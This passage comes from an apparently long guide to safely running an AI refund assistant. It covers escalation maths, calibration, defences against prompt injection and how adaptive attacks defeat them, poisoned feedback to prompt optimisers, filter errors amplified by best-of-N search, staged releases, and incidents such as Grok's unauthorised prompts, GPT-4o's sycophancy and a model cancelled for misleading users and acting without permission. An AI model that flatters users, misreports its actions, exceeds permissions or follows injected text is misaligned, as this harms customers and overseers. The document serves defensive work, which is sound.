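Most of the gain comes from growing several playbooks and having the option to use none of them. Measuring the blocks added only about one point here, but three when the playbooks grew for longer. The chosen playbooks were also 40% shorter on average. At worst, the method scored 0.8 points lower than using no playbook.

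Estimating each block's effect this way takes extra runs. With $n$ runs, the standard error of each effect is about $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores. For the refund assistant at 90% accuracy, $\sigma$ is about 0.3, so 400 runs give a standard error of 3 points and 3,600 runs give 1 point. At the token price assumed earlier, 3,600 runs cost about £11. However, repeating the same 150 cases doesn't measure how a lesson affects messages unlike them, so the practice cases need to cover late returns, damage claims and requests that the assistant should refuse.

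It makes sense for the shop to collect lessons during the week and add them as one tested batch. If lessons took effect immediately, a weekly test would come too late, because the assistant handles 14,000 messages between tests and one bad refund may be enough to change its behaviour. The batch should pass both the refund tests and a separate set of safety tests, since Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe even though they learned from harmless work. The drawback is that a useful lesson waits up to a week.

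The shop should also save a dated copy of the playbook before each batch so that it can restore an earlier version, which takes seconds. Deleting one bad lesson may not undo its influence. While "Approving quickly earns good ratings" was in use, it would have led to more quick approvals, more good ratings and more lessons of the same kind. Restoring the copy from before that lesson removes all of these lessons, along with any good ones learned since.

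Chen and colleagues found little research on removing such later lessons, or on whether a repair lasts once learning resumes. If the assistant still learns from ratings after the restoration, it will probably write the same rule again, so the shop has to change the feedback before it switches learning back on and repeat the tests after the next few batches.

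## Limiting the harm of a wrong or manipulated answer

However carefully the shop tests its prompts and lessons, the assistant will still make some mistakes, and some customers will try to cause them. The shop can limit the harm by passing doubtful cases to a clerk before any money moves and by restricting what the assistant can do.

### When to escalate

Suppose a wrong refund costs £50 (more than the £30 average for all wrong decisions), and a clerk can settle a case reliably for £4. If $p$ is the chance that a proposed refund is wrong, paying it automatically loses £50 × $p$ on average. Escalating is cheaper when

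$$50p > 4, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{4}{50} = 0.08.$$

The shop should therefore escalate whenever the chance of error exceeds 8%. Statisticians call this Chow's reject rule, and *To Make, or to Buy* (Parikh, 2026) applies it to the economics of recent classification models. If the clerks are wrong 2% of the time, the expected cost of a review is £4 + 0.02 × £50 = £5, and the threshold rises to 10%.

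The threshold should also depend on the amount. If the loss is simply the sum paid out, the shop should escalate a case involving a £34 kettle when the chance of error is above 12%, and one involving a £2,000 sofa when it is above 0.2%.

### Checking the model's confidence

The shop needs an estimate of $p$ to apply this rule. The schema's "escalate" value is only a yes or no, so it doesn't provide one. The shop can use the model's token probabilities, count how often repeated runs agree, or prompt the model for a confidence estimate. It could also use a decision model, which picks from a fixed list and returns a probability for every option. Token probabilities can be misleading when the decoder enforces a schema, because masking inflates the probabilities of the allowed answers.

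Confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 90% of answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. To check this, clerks label a random sample of cases, and the shop groups them by stated confidence. Here is an invented result for 500 proposed refunds:

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Average confidence | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 or more | 300 | 99% | 98% |
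| 0.92 to 0.96 | 100 | 93% | 88% |
| Below 0.92 | 100 | 80% | 70% |

An 8% chance of error corresponds to a confidence of 0.92, so a shop that trusts these numbers would escalate only the bottom row. It would then pay for 18 wrong refunds and 100 reviews, a total of £1,300. But 12% of the refunds in the middle row are wrong, which costs £6 per case on average. Escalating that row too lowers the total to £1,100, compared with £2,400 with no escalation. The 12% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the shop should label more cases in that row before setting a threshold.

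The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger in practice. *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (Islam, 2026) reports how well a decision model called Jev sorted bank customers' messages into 77 types. When Jev's confidence was 1.0, it was right 97.5% of the time, which would still be too unreliable for the sofa. When its confidence was between 0.6 and 0.7, it was right only 44% of the time.

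Islam reduced the calibration error by a third using only 50 labelled messages. The method, temperature scaling, adjusts every probability with a single number $T$:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

With $T = 2$, probabilities of 0.9 for "refund" and 0.1 for "refuse" become 0.75 and 0.25. The ranking of the options stays the same, so this adjustment changes which cases the shop escalates but not what the model decides. Many teams skip this step, and *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) notes that people often keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task.

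A metric can also reward good calibration. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models, gives each answer from a decision model a score of

$$50 \times \big(1 + c - (p - c)^2\big),$$

where $p$ is now the model's confidence in its answer, and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer scores 32 with a confidence of 0.6 and 9.5 with a confidence of 0.9. This score averages over every possible threshold, so a shop that knows its own costs can do better by using them directly.

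Calibration can fail when the inputs change. Suppose that, among refunds with a confidence of 0.93, the assistant is right about 95% of plain returns and 75% of damage claims. If one in ten is a damage claim, 93% of the answers are right, which matches the stated confidence. If the new courier raises that share to four in ten, only 87% are right, but the stated confidence is still 0.93, so the shop keeps paying refunds that it should escalate. A rule change can do more harm, because an assistant with the old return period in its prompt may be very confident and wrong. The shop can repeat the check on the cases that clerks label each week, and should also repeat it after any change of prompt or model.

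### How often leading models guess

Some of the best models answer a large share of the questions they should decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives, divided by the number of questions it answers wrongly, answers only partly correctly or declines.

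In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put this rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

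A high rate matters less in a model that knows more, because it has fewer questions left to guess at. The table combines the October results with those for Claude Fable 5.2 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some percentages are calculated from the published scores. The last column assumes that a wrong answer costs £50 and that a person handles each question the model doesn't fully answer, for £4.

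| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Cost per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | £640 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 18% | £920 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | £400 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | £300 |

Argon costs the least of the four because it rarely guesses, even though it has the least knowledge. If a review cost £20 instead of £4, Fable would be the cheapest.

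These questions test recall, whereas the refund assistant is given the order and the rules, so the results are most relevant when a fact is missing. The results also depend on settings. Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. The shop should measure guessing on its own incomplete cases, with the settings it will use.

### Prompt injection

Someone may also cause a wrong answer deliberately through prompt injection, which is text in an input that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the operator. It works because the system prompt, the order record and the customer's message all reach the model as one stream of tokens. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SQL injection, in which a database runs a user's input as a command. Programmers solved that problem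 by setting the structure of each query before adding the user's input, but ordinary language has no such structure to set.

Most research assumes that the user is honest and that the attack comes from a document, such as a web page or an email. The refund assistant's problem is harder because the customer writing the message may be the attacker.

The result of testing a defence depends on the attacker used. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker keeps changing the attack until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers and concluded that nobody should call a defence robust based on static tests alone. According to Narisetty and colleagues, most of the 12 had originally reported attack success near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. *Benchmarking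 Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites another study whose attacks got past all eight defences it tested.

### How well the defences hold

The defence with the least overhead is to label outside text as data, as the shop's template does when it calls the customer's message "information to assess, not instructions". Other versions put special marks around the text or repeat the real request after it. This adds a few tokens and should reduce task completion very little, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against two common versions.

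Developers can also train a model to prioritise the system prompt over the user, and the user over documents. Adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model with a related kind of training. Two earlier methods also failed often, and models trained with them did their ordinary tasks less well under attack. Newer models resist single attempts better. In a test on coding tasks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. The shop can therefore reduce its risk somewhat by limiting how many times one customer can try. Better models may not solve the problem, because attackers can use them too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that resistance falls as the attacker's model becomes more capable.

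Filters are usually small models that read outside text first and block anything that looks like an injection. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested a filter called PIGuard with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. It stopped every static attack, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once the attacker adapted. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacks on two other filters succeeded more than 90% of the time. The results aren't directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues' attacker had a small budget and could see only whether an attack had worked. False alarms also prevent some tasks from being completed. If a filter wrongly flagged 2% of the shop's 2,000 daily messages, clerks would have 40 extra cases a day, at a cost of £160.

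The last kind of defence limits what the model can do after reading untrusted text, because the text may fool it. One such system, CaMeL, labels each piece of data with its source, and ordinary code checks the labels before any tool runs. In a static test, no attack within CaMeL's scope succeeded. With CaMeL, the model completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without it, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. Another system, Progent, checks every tool call against written rules about what the agent may do.

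Progent has also done well against adaptive attackers. Of the five defences that had nearly eliminated static attacks on the GPT-4o-mini agent, Ma and colleagues found that only Progent remained effective. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed specifically for Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They used a single handwritten attack template, so a stronger attacker might still get through. Even so, limiting actions has the best evidence of the four approaches. Ma and colleagues found that most of the ten defences they tested either were insecure or left many tasks uncompleted.

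### Containing the customer's message

The shop can't copy these systems unchanged. Many of them use the user's request to decide which actions to allow, which gives no protection when the user is the attacker. A strict ban on payments after the model has read untrusted text would also end automatic refunds, because every refund starts with a customer's message.

The shop can instead limit what the message can change. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user leaves the choice of action to whatever the agent reads. The refund assistant's model could therefore be restricted to picking the reason for the return from a short list, such as "unwanted", "damaged" and "wrong item". Code would determine everything else, including which bank card to refund. A customer who completely controlled the model could make it report the wrong reason, but they could do that anyway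 by lying about the reason. This design is less flexible, because unusual requests that don't fit the list go to a clerk.

### False feedback in a prompt optimiser

An attacker who can't change today's decision may still be able to influence tomorrow's prompt. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, ran TextGrad on GPT-4.1 for 50 steps using harmful requests, and then measured how often the model complied with new ones. It began at 7% to 8%. The table shows the change under the worst prompt from any step:

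| What the optimiser received | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Honest scores for helpfulness | −2 |
| Honest scores for correctness | +18 |
| Honest helpfulness scores, with fake feedback inside the requests | +23 |
| The same, with 10% of the data poisoned | +10 |
| The same as the third row, with possible fake feedback marked | +7 |
| Scores for harmfulness, presented as helpfulness | +48 |

The second row involved no tampering, but the choice of metric alone did nearly as much harm as the fake feedback. Unlike the correctness score, the helpfulness score seems to have partly rewarded safety, so optimising for correctness did less to preserve the model's refusals.

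These figures are higher than an ordinary business should expect, because all the training requests were harmful and the researchers counted the worst prompt rather than the last. Marking worked well here, but adaptive attackers have defeated similar marking elsewhere. A better protection is for the shop to store clerks' notes and scores where customers can't write, and pass them to the reflection model separately from customers' messages. Zhao and colleagues also suggest scoring with several independent metrics and investigating when the metrics disagree.

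### Search that finds a filter's mistakes

Optimisation can also defeat a safety filter when nobody is attacking it. A common design generates several answers, removes those that a filter judges unsafe and returns the one with the highest quality score. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how the search can pick out the filter's errors. Suppose 1% of answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and they happen to score higher than every safe answer. The chance of returning one from $N$ answers is then

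$$1 - 0.99^N,$$

which is 1% for one answer, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. The filter is no less accurate than before, but the search gives its rare mistakes many more chances to win.

The effect was smaller in practice. On 714 harmful test requests, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. When Wachi and colleagues replaced only the model that scored quality, the share fell to 6.8%. Whether more search does harm therefore depends on how the quality score ranks the unsafe answers that pass the filter. Another remedy keeps the final choice closer to a random pick from the answers that passed. This helped with the first scoring model, but with the second the unsafe share was 8.7%, slightly worse than taking the top answer. It also can't remove unsafe answers that the filter has let through.

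A prompt optimiser that uses a model judge as a safety gate also combines a fallible filter with a search for the highest score. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a search that learns from earlier scores could amplify errors more, but they didn't test this. As a precaution, the shop can have a clerk, or a second filter that the optimiser never used, check the winning prompt's answers.

### Permissions, spending limits and delays

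Some protections don't depend on the model. The first is to give each part of the program only the access it needs. The module that reads the message can look up orders, but code should restrict it to orders from the customer's own account. The payment code should refund each order only once, only to the original card and never for more than the customer paid. A dishonest customer can then still get their own money back and keep the goods, but can't take anyone else's money.

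The second is a set of spending limits. Suppose the shop pays 1,000 refunds a day, averaging £40 each. It could require a clerk's approval for any refund above £100, any refund that takes a customer's total for the month above £150, and every refund once the day's total reaches £50,000. One account can then automatically receive at most £150 a month, whatever the model writes, and a fault that affects every case can add at most £10,000 to a normal day's £40,000. The limit per customer matters most, because without it one person could use up the daily total, and everyone else's refunds would then need a clerk's approval.

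Spending limits won't catch an outdated rule, because an assistant that still applies the old return period keeps paying the same daily total.

A lower limit on automatic refunds sends more refunds to review. If 8% of refunds exceed £100, a £100 limit leads to 80 reviews a day, which cost £320. A £50 limit would halve the largest automatic refund, but if 25% of refunds exceeded it, the reviews would cost £1,000 a day. Under the escalation rule, reviewing a £75 refund is worth the cost only when the chance of error is above 5.3%. If the assistant is wrong on 2% of such refunds, the lower limit is justified only as protection against manipulation that the shop's tests haven't measured.

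The third protection is to make actions reversible. For unwanted goods, the shop can approve the return at once but pay only when the warehouse scans the parcel. Wrongly approving the kettle's return then costs the shop postage and a resale, instead of £34 and the kettle. For broken goods that nobody sends back, the shop could hold each payment for 24 hours. This takes no clerk time, but customers wait longer. It also helps only if someone finds the error within a day, which might happen through the nightly run of old cases but usually not through the weekly labelling.

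A reply can't be reversed once the customer has read it. Narisetty and colleagues found that systems that limit actions are generally weaker at preventing information leaks. The shop's best protection against revealing another customer's address is to keep all other customers' orders out of the prompt.

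## Releasing a change and watching its effects

Permissions and spending limits reduce the damage from a bad decision, but the shop will keep changing the program that makes the decisions. A new prompt can pass every test and still do harm, because customers send messages that nobody thought to test. The shop should therefore release changes in stages, so that a bad one reaches few customers and staff can undo it quickly.

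### Recording what each release contains

The assistant's behaviour depends on much more than the wording of one prompt. The shop should give every part a version number, and give each tested combination a release number:

```
release 47
  reading prompt      8
  decision prompt    12
  schema              5
  tool descriptions   9
  payment checks      6
  model              pinned name
  settings           medium effort, 800-token limit
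```

The log stores the release number with every decision. If complaints rise on Thursday, staff can see which release was used for those customers and what changed in it.

Code assembles the prompt from several pieces, so the text that reaches the model may differ from the text that people reviewed. The shop can catch this by comparing the fingerprints of the two texts. A fingerprint is a short string computed from the whole text, and it changes if even one character does. The shop should compute it before inserting the rules, the order and the customer's message, because these differ from case to case.

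The table of rules stays outside the release because its rows take effect and expire on set dates. A new return period also has to apply to every customer on the same day, so the shop can test it in advance but can't try it on a few customers first.

### A trial on copied messages

Once release 47 has passed all the tests, the shop can send it copies of live messages while release 46 keeps answering customers. Engineers call this shadow testing. The new release can look up real orders, but its payment tool is a dummy and nobody receives its replies.

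Clerks need to check only the cases where the two releases disagree. Suppose the shop copies 4,000 messages over two days, and the decisions differ on 160. Clerks judge these without knowing which release made which decision, and find that the new release was right in 90 cases, the old one in 50 and neither in 20. The new release is therefore right in 40 more cases out of 4,000, a gain of one percentage point, which is worth about £600 a day to the shop. Checking the 160 cases takes eight hours, whereas labelling all 4,000 would take 200. The cases where the releases agree can't affect the difference in accuracy, but leaving them unchecked may miss mistakes that both releases make.

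A trial like this can't show how customers react. If the new release asks a question where the old one made a decision, there is no customer to answer it. If the new model comes from another provider, the shop needs permission to send customers' messages to that company.

### A small share, compared with a control group

Next, the shop gives the new release to a small share of real customers. The right share depends on traffic. A bank with millions of conversations can learn a lot from 1%, but 1% of the shop's messages is only 20 a day. At that rate, it would take five days to collect the 100 cases that clerks label in a weekly check. At 10%, it takes half a day. A fault that would cost £12,000 a day across all customers, like the outdated return period, costs £1,200 a day at 10%.

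Code should assign customers to releases at random, using their account numbers, so that each customer always gets the same release. Otherwise, a customer could receive two different answers about the same product, or keep writing until they got a reply from the more generous release.

The remaining customers are the control group. The shop should compare the two releases over the same days, because comparing this week's new release with last week's old one would confuse the effect of the prompt with that of a sale, a postal strike or Christmas. It should compare clerks' labels, money refunded, escalations, repeat messages and cut-off outputs, and give customers' ratings little weight, because people tend to be pleased with refunds they shouldn't have received.

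The shop should decide in advance how long each stage lasts and what would end it. If it checks the results every day and expands the release on the first good result, it will often mistake luck for improvement. It can stop at any time if the change is causing harm. A reasonable plan would be three days at 10%, a full week at 50% to cover the weekend, and then everyone. Some errors take longer to appear, such as a missing refund that a customer notices only when the bank statement arrives.

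### Keeping a way back

Rolling back means restoring the whole previous release, because its parts have been tested only together. The current rules table stays in place. A rollback can fail if the old prompt relies on something that has since changed, such as a renamed tool or a model that the provider has retired. The shop should therefore run the previous release through the current tests before each launch, and practise switching back to it.

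Restoring the old release leaves the new one's wrong decisions in place. Staff can find the affected cases by release number, then pay customers whom the new release wrongly refused and honour any promises it made. Staff also need a way to send every case to clerks during the investigation, though clerks can't keep up with the full volume for long.

An urgent prompt edit may be faster than a rollback, but it won't have been properly tested. Soon afterwards, it should go through the same tests and staged release as any other change.

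### Nubank's card-delivery assistant

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million customers, used a similar procedure for an assistant that answers customers who ask where their new card is. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, which Nubank engineers presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, describes the procedure in unusual detail.

The engineers divided the prompt into separately versioned parts:

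- instructions on the assistant's role, limits and style
- routines, which turn the procedures for human staff into ordered steps
- macros, which are reply templates that the model adapts
- tool descriptions and rules for using the tools
- a working memory of what the assistant has learned in the conversation.

Model judges tested each new version on criteria such as whether the assistant had collected a full address before sending a replacement card. To build the judges, three analysts labelled each example and wrote down their reasons, and GEPA used the labels and reasons to improve the judges' prompts. Versions that scored badly never reached customers. The engineers first released the others to 1% of traffic, then increased the share while they monitored the results.

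They later used the same procedure for four more assistants. The table shows the changes in points compared with each assistant's control:

| Assistant | Satisfaction | Self-service rate | Satisfaction compared with expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt management | +40 | +2.9 | −23.6 |
| Card management | +38.3 | +4.8 | −1.1 |
| Card delivery | +37 | +29 | −10 |
| Product explanation | +12.3 | −1.5 | −6.2 |
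| Credit limits | +4.5 | +7.5 | −7.1 |

The self-service rate is the share of cases settled without human help. Satisfaction is a net promoter score, normally the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would warn others against it. A customer who moves from one group to the other counts twice, so a 37-point rise could come from fewer than one in five customers changing their opinion.

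The gain for card delivery came partly from new tools, not only from better prompts. The original assistant could only search a knowledge base and pass customers to staff. Later versions could track deliveries, look up customer data and order a replacement card. Someone whose card is lost mainly wants a new one, so the ability to order one probably accounts for much of the rise in self-service. The engineers didn't test the new tools with the old prompt for comparison.

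Later versions also detected frustrated customers and passed them to staff. This can raise the assistant's satisfaction score and lower the staff's, because staff then handle the most annoyed customers. It can't explain the whole result, since the share of cases that reached staff fell, but it makes the comparison with expert staff less fair than it appears in the table.

Nubank's results are also weak evidence for using GEPA on the assistant itself, because the engineers used it only on the judges. GEPA raised the accuracy of the four judges with published results by 3 to 20 points. The judge that checked addresses gained the most, rising from 68.9% to 88.9%. Testing used 30% of that judge's 90 labelled examples, so 88.9% means 24 right out of 27. A judge that always gave the more common verdict would have got 21 right. The paper gives a margin of error of zero, but this covers only variation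 between repeated runs on the same examples. With 27 examples, the standard error is about 6 points.

Different models also agreed more often when they used the improved judging prompts. On one criterion, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0 to 0.745. According to the paper, kappa started at 0 because GPT-4.1-mini gave the same verdict every time. That would make it about 51% accurate on that test, but the paper reports 77.8% for the same model and starting prompt, so at least one of these figures must come from a different set-up.

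The engineers' main claim is that offline tests predict results with real customers. Across 11 versions, those that reduced judged failures the most, by about 20 to 25 points, also raised customer satisfaction the most, and one that improved little in the tests had almost no effect on satisfaction. This is encouraging, but new tools could have improved both measures. Customers also never used the versions that the judges rejected, so nobody knows how many would have done well.

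When the engineers moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, they had to add one instruction. GPT-4.1 looked up the customer's details unprompted before replying, but GPT-5 often didn't, so the new instruction required the assistant to call its tools before writing any reply that depends on customer data. With this instruction, GPT-5 failed less often than GPT-4.1 on every criterion except brevity, and customers' results improved too. Tursio had a similar problem when it moved to GPT-4.1, which seemed more literal than the model it replaced.

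Nubank's engineers ran all their tests before changing models, but they argue that editing one step of a routine doesn't require retesting the whole prompt. Teams should be wary of this shortcut, because a line that seems minor can affect work it doesn't mention, as Anthropic discovered in 2026.

### Three overlapping changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, some users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

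| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept removing it | 26 March | 10 April |
| A system prompt line to make answers shorter | 16 April | 20 April |

The new line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. It had passed several weeks of internal tests. Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests only after the complaints. One of those tests showed a 3% drop for two models. The company believes the line caused the damage in combination with other prompt changes. With 150 validation cases, the shop would usually miss a drop of that size.

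The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. The three changes reached different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general, inconsistent decline and were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. A release number on every session would have made it easier to compare users who had each change with those who didn't.

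Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and tests the effect of individual lines. It also adds a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. More Anthropic staff will use the exact version that customers have.

### Grok and the prompts nobody approved

xAI's three Grok incidents in 2025 had a different cause, because the instructions that caused them had bypassed the usual checks. In February, an employee added an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users could read the prompt, some of them noticed the line, and xAI removed it. As Fortune (2025) reported, xAI's Igor Babuschkin took this as evidence that "the system is working as it should".

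On 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began to post about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said that the change was unauthorised and that it instructed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the person who made the edit bypassed xAI's existing review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent unreviewed edits and have staff watch for problems around the clock.

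In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to the code around the model on 7 July added old instructions to the prompt, including instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok then echoed the extremist posts it was replying to. xAI switched it off after 16 hours, found the responsible lines by testing the prompt without them, and deleted all the old instructions. It then reran its tests, including simulations of the conversations that had gone wrong.

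xAI's statement describes fairly thorough testing before a release, including tests of the system prompt with many kinds of user. Those tests couldn't have caught instructions that other code added later. There is also some doubt about the explanation. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to an update made over the weekend, whereas xAI dates the faulty one to Monday night.

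Publishing the prompts didn't help much either. The software developer Simon Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts. The line may have been older than the published record, but people who relied on that record couldn't have known Grok was using the line. Willison recommended publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live.

For the refund assistant, the server can compare the prompt's fingerprint with a list of approved fingerprints before each model call, and escalate the case if there is no match. This would catch both an employee's secret edit and faulty code, provided that no one can change the list on their own.

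### GPT-4o passed its customer test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked good separately. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well in most offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reaction.

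The user trial couldn't settle the matter because it also relied on signals such as thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to please users will tend to score well on these.

The full release took about a day, which left little time to learn from the first customers. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began a rollback that took around 24 hours. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over concerns about behaviour, even when the metrics are good.

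### Habits that outlast a rollback

If a fault develops over several model versions, the previous version may have it too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins too often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and no evaluation had flagged it.

The main clue came from grouping responses by the personality users had chosen. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI had rewarded playful language when training that personality and had unknowingly given higher rewards to creature metaphors. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, probably helped by later training on text the models had written.

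OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so the company added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent. The fault was harmless, but a habit such as promising refunds too readily could spread in the same way. The shop can look for such habits by comparing releases separately for each kind of customer and message.

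Instructions that correct a habit can also go too far. In December 2026, OpenAI began to fix ChatGPT's reluctance to use people's names. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told an earlier model to use names less often and now admits that it overcorrected.

Tests sometimes stop a bad release. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks before its planned launch. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but more likely to mislead users about what it had done and to act without permission. It might still have beaten its predecessor on a test that measured only completed tasks. The same faults could lead the refund assistant to tell customers about refunds that the shop never paid.

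### How regulated fields approve changes

A shop can decide for itself when to release a prompt, but the maker of a medical device may need a regulator's permission. Asking for it before every update would be slow, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the agency's guidance on AI software, which it finalised in December 2024, the plan has three parts:

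- a description of the changes that the maker expects to make
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with the results they must achieve
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new review.

The EU AI Act applies a similar principle to high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A lender that replaces its model without having planned for the change might need a new assessment, even if the prompt stays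 the same. A refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A team should check the law in force before relying on either set of dates.

The shop could write its own simple plan. New wording, worked examples and model updates could go ahead if they passed agreed tests, but a new tool or a higher limit on automatic refunds would need a manager's approval.

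The plan could also relax human review in stages. For each new release, a clerk could approve the first 100 decisions before payment, which takes five hours. Clerks could then check the next 400 after payment, which takes 20 hours, and after that only the usual weekly sample.

Checking this many decisions gives only modest confidence that serious errors are rare. If clerks find none in the first 100 decisions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. If they find none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. The count should restart with every release, because otherwise a new model released after the 500th decision would start with only weekly checks.
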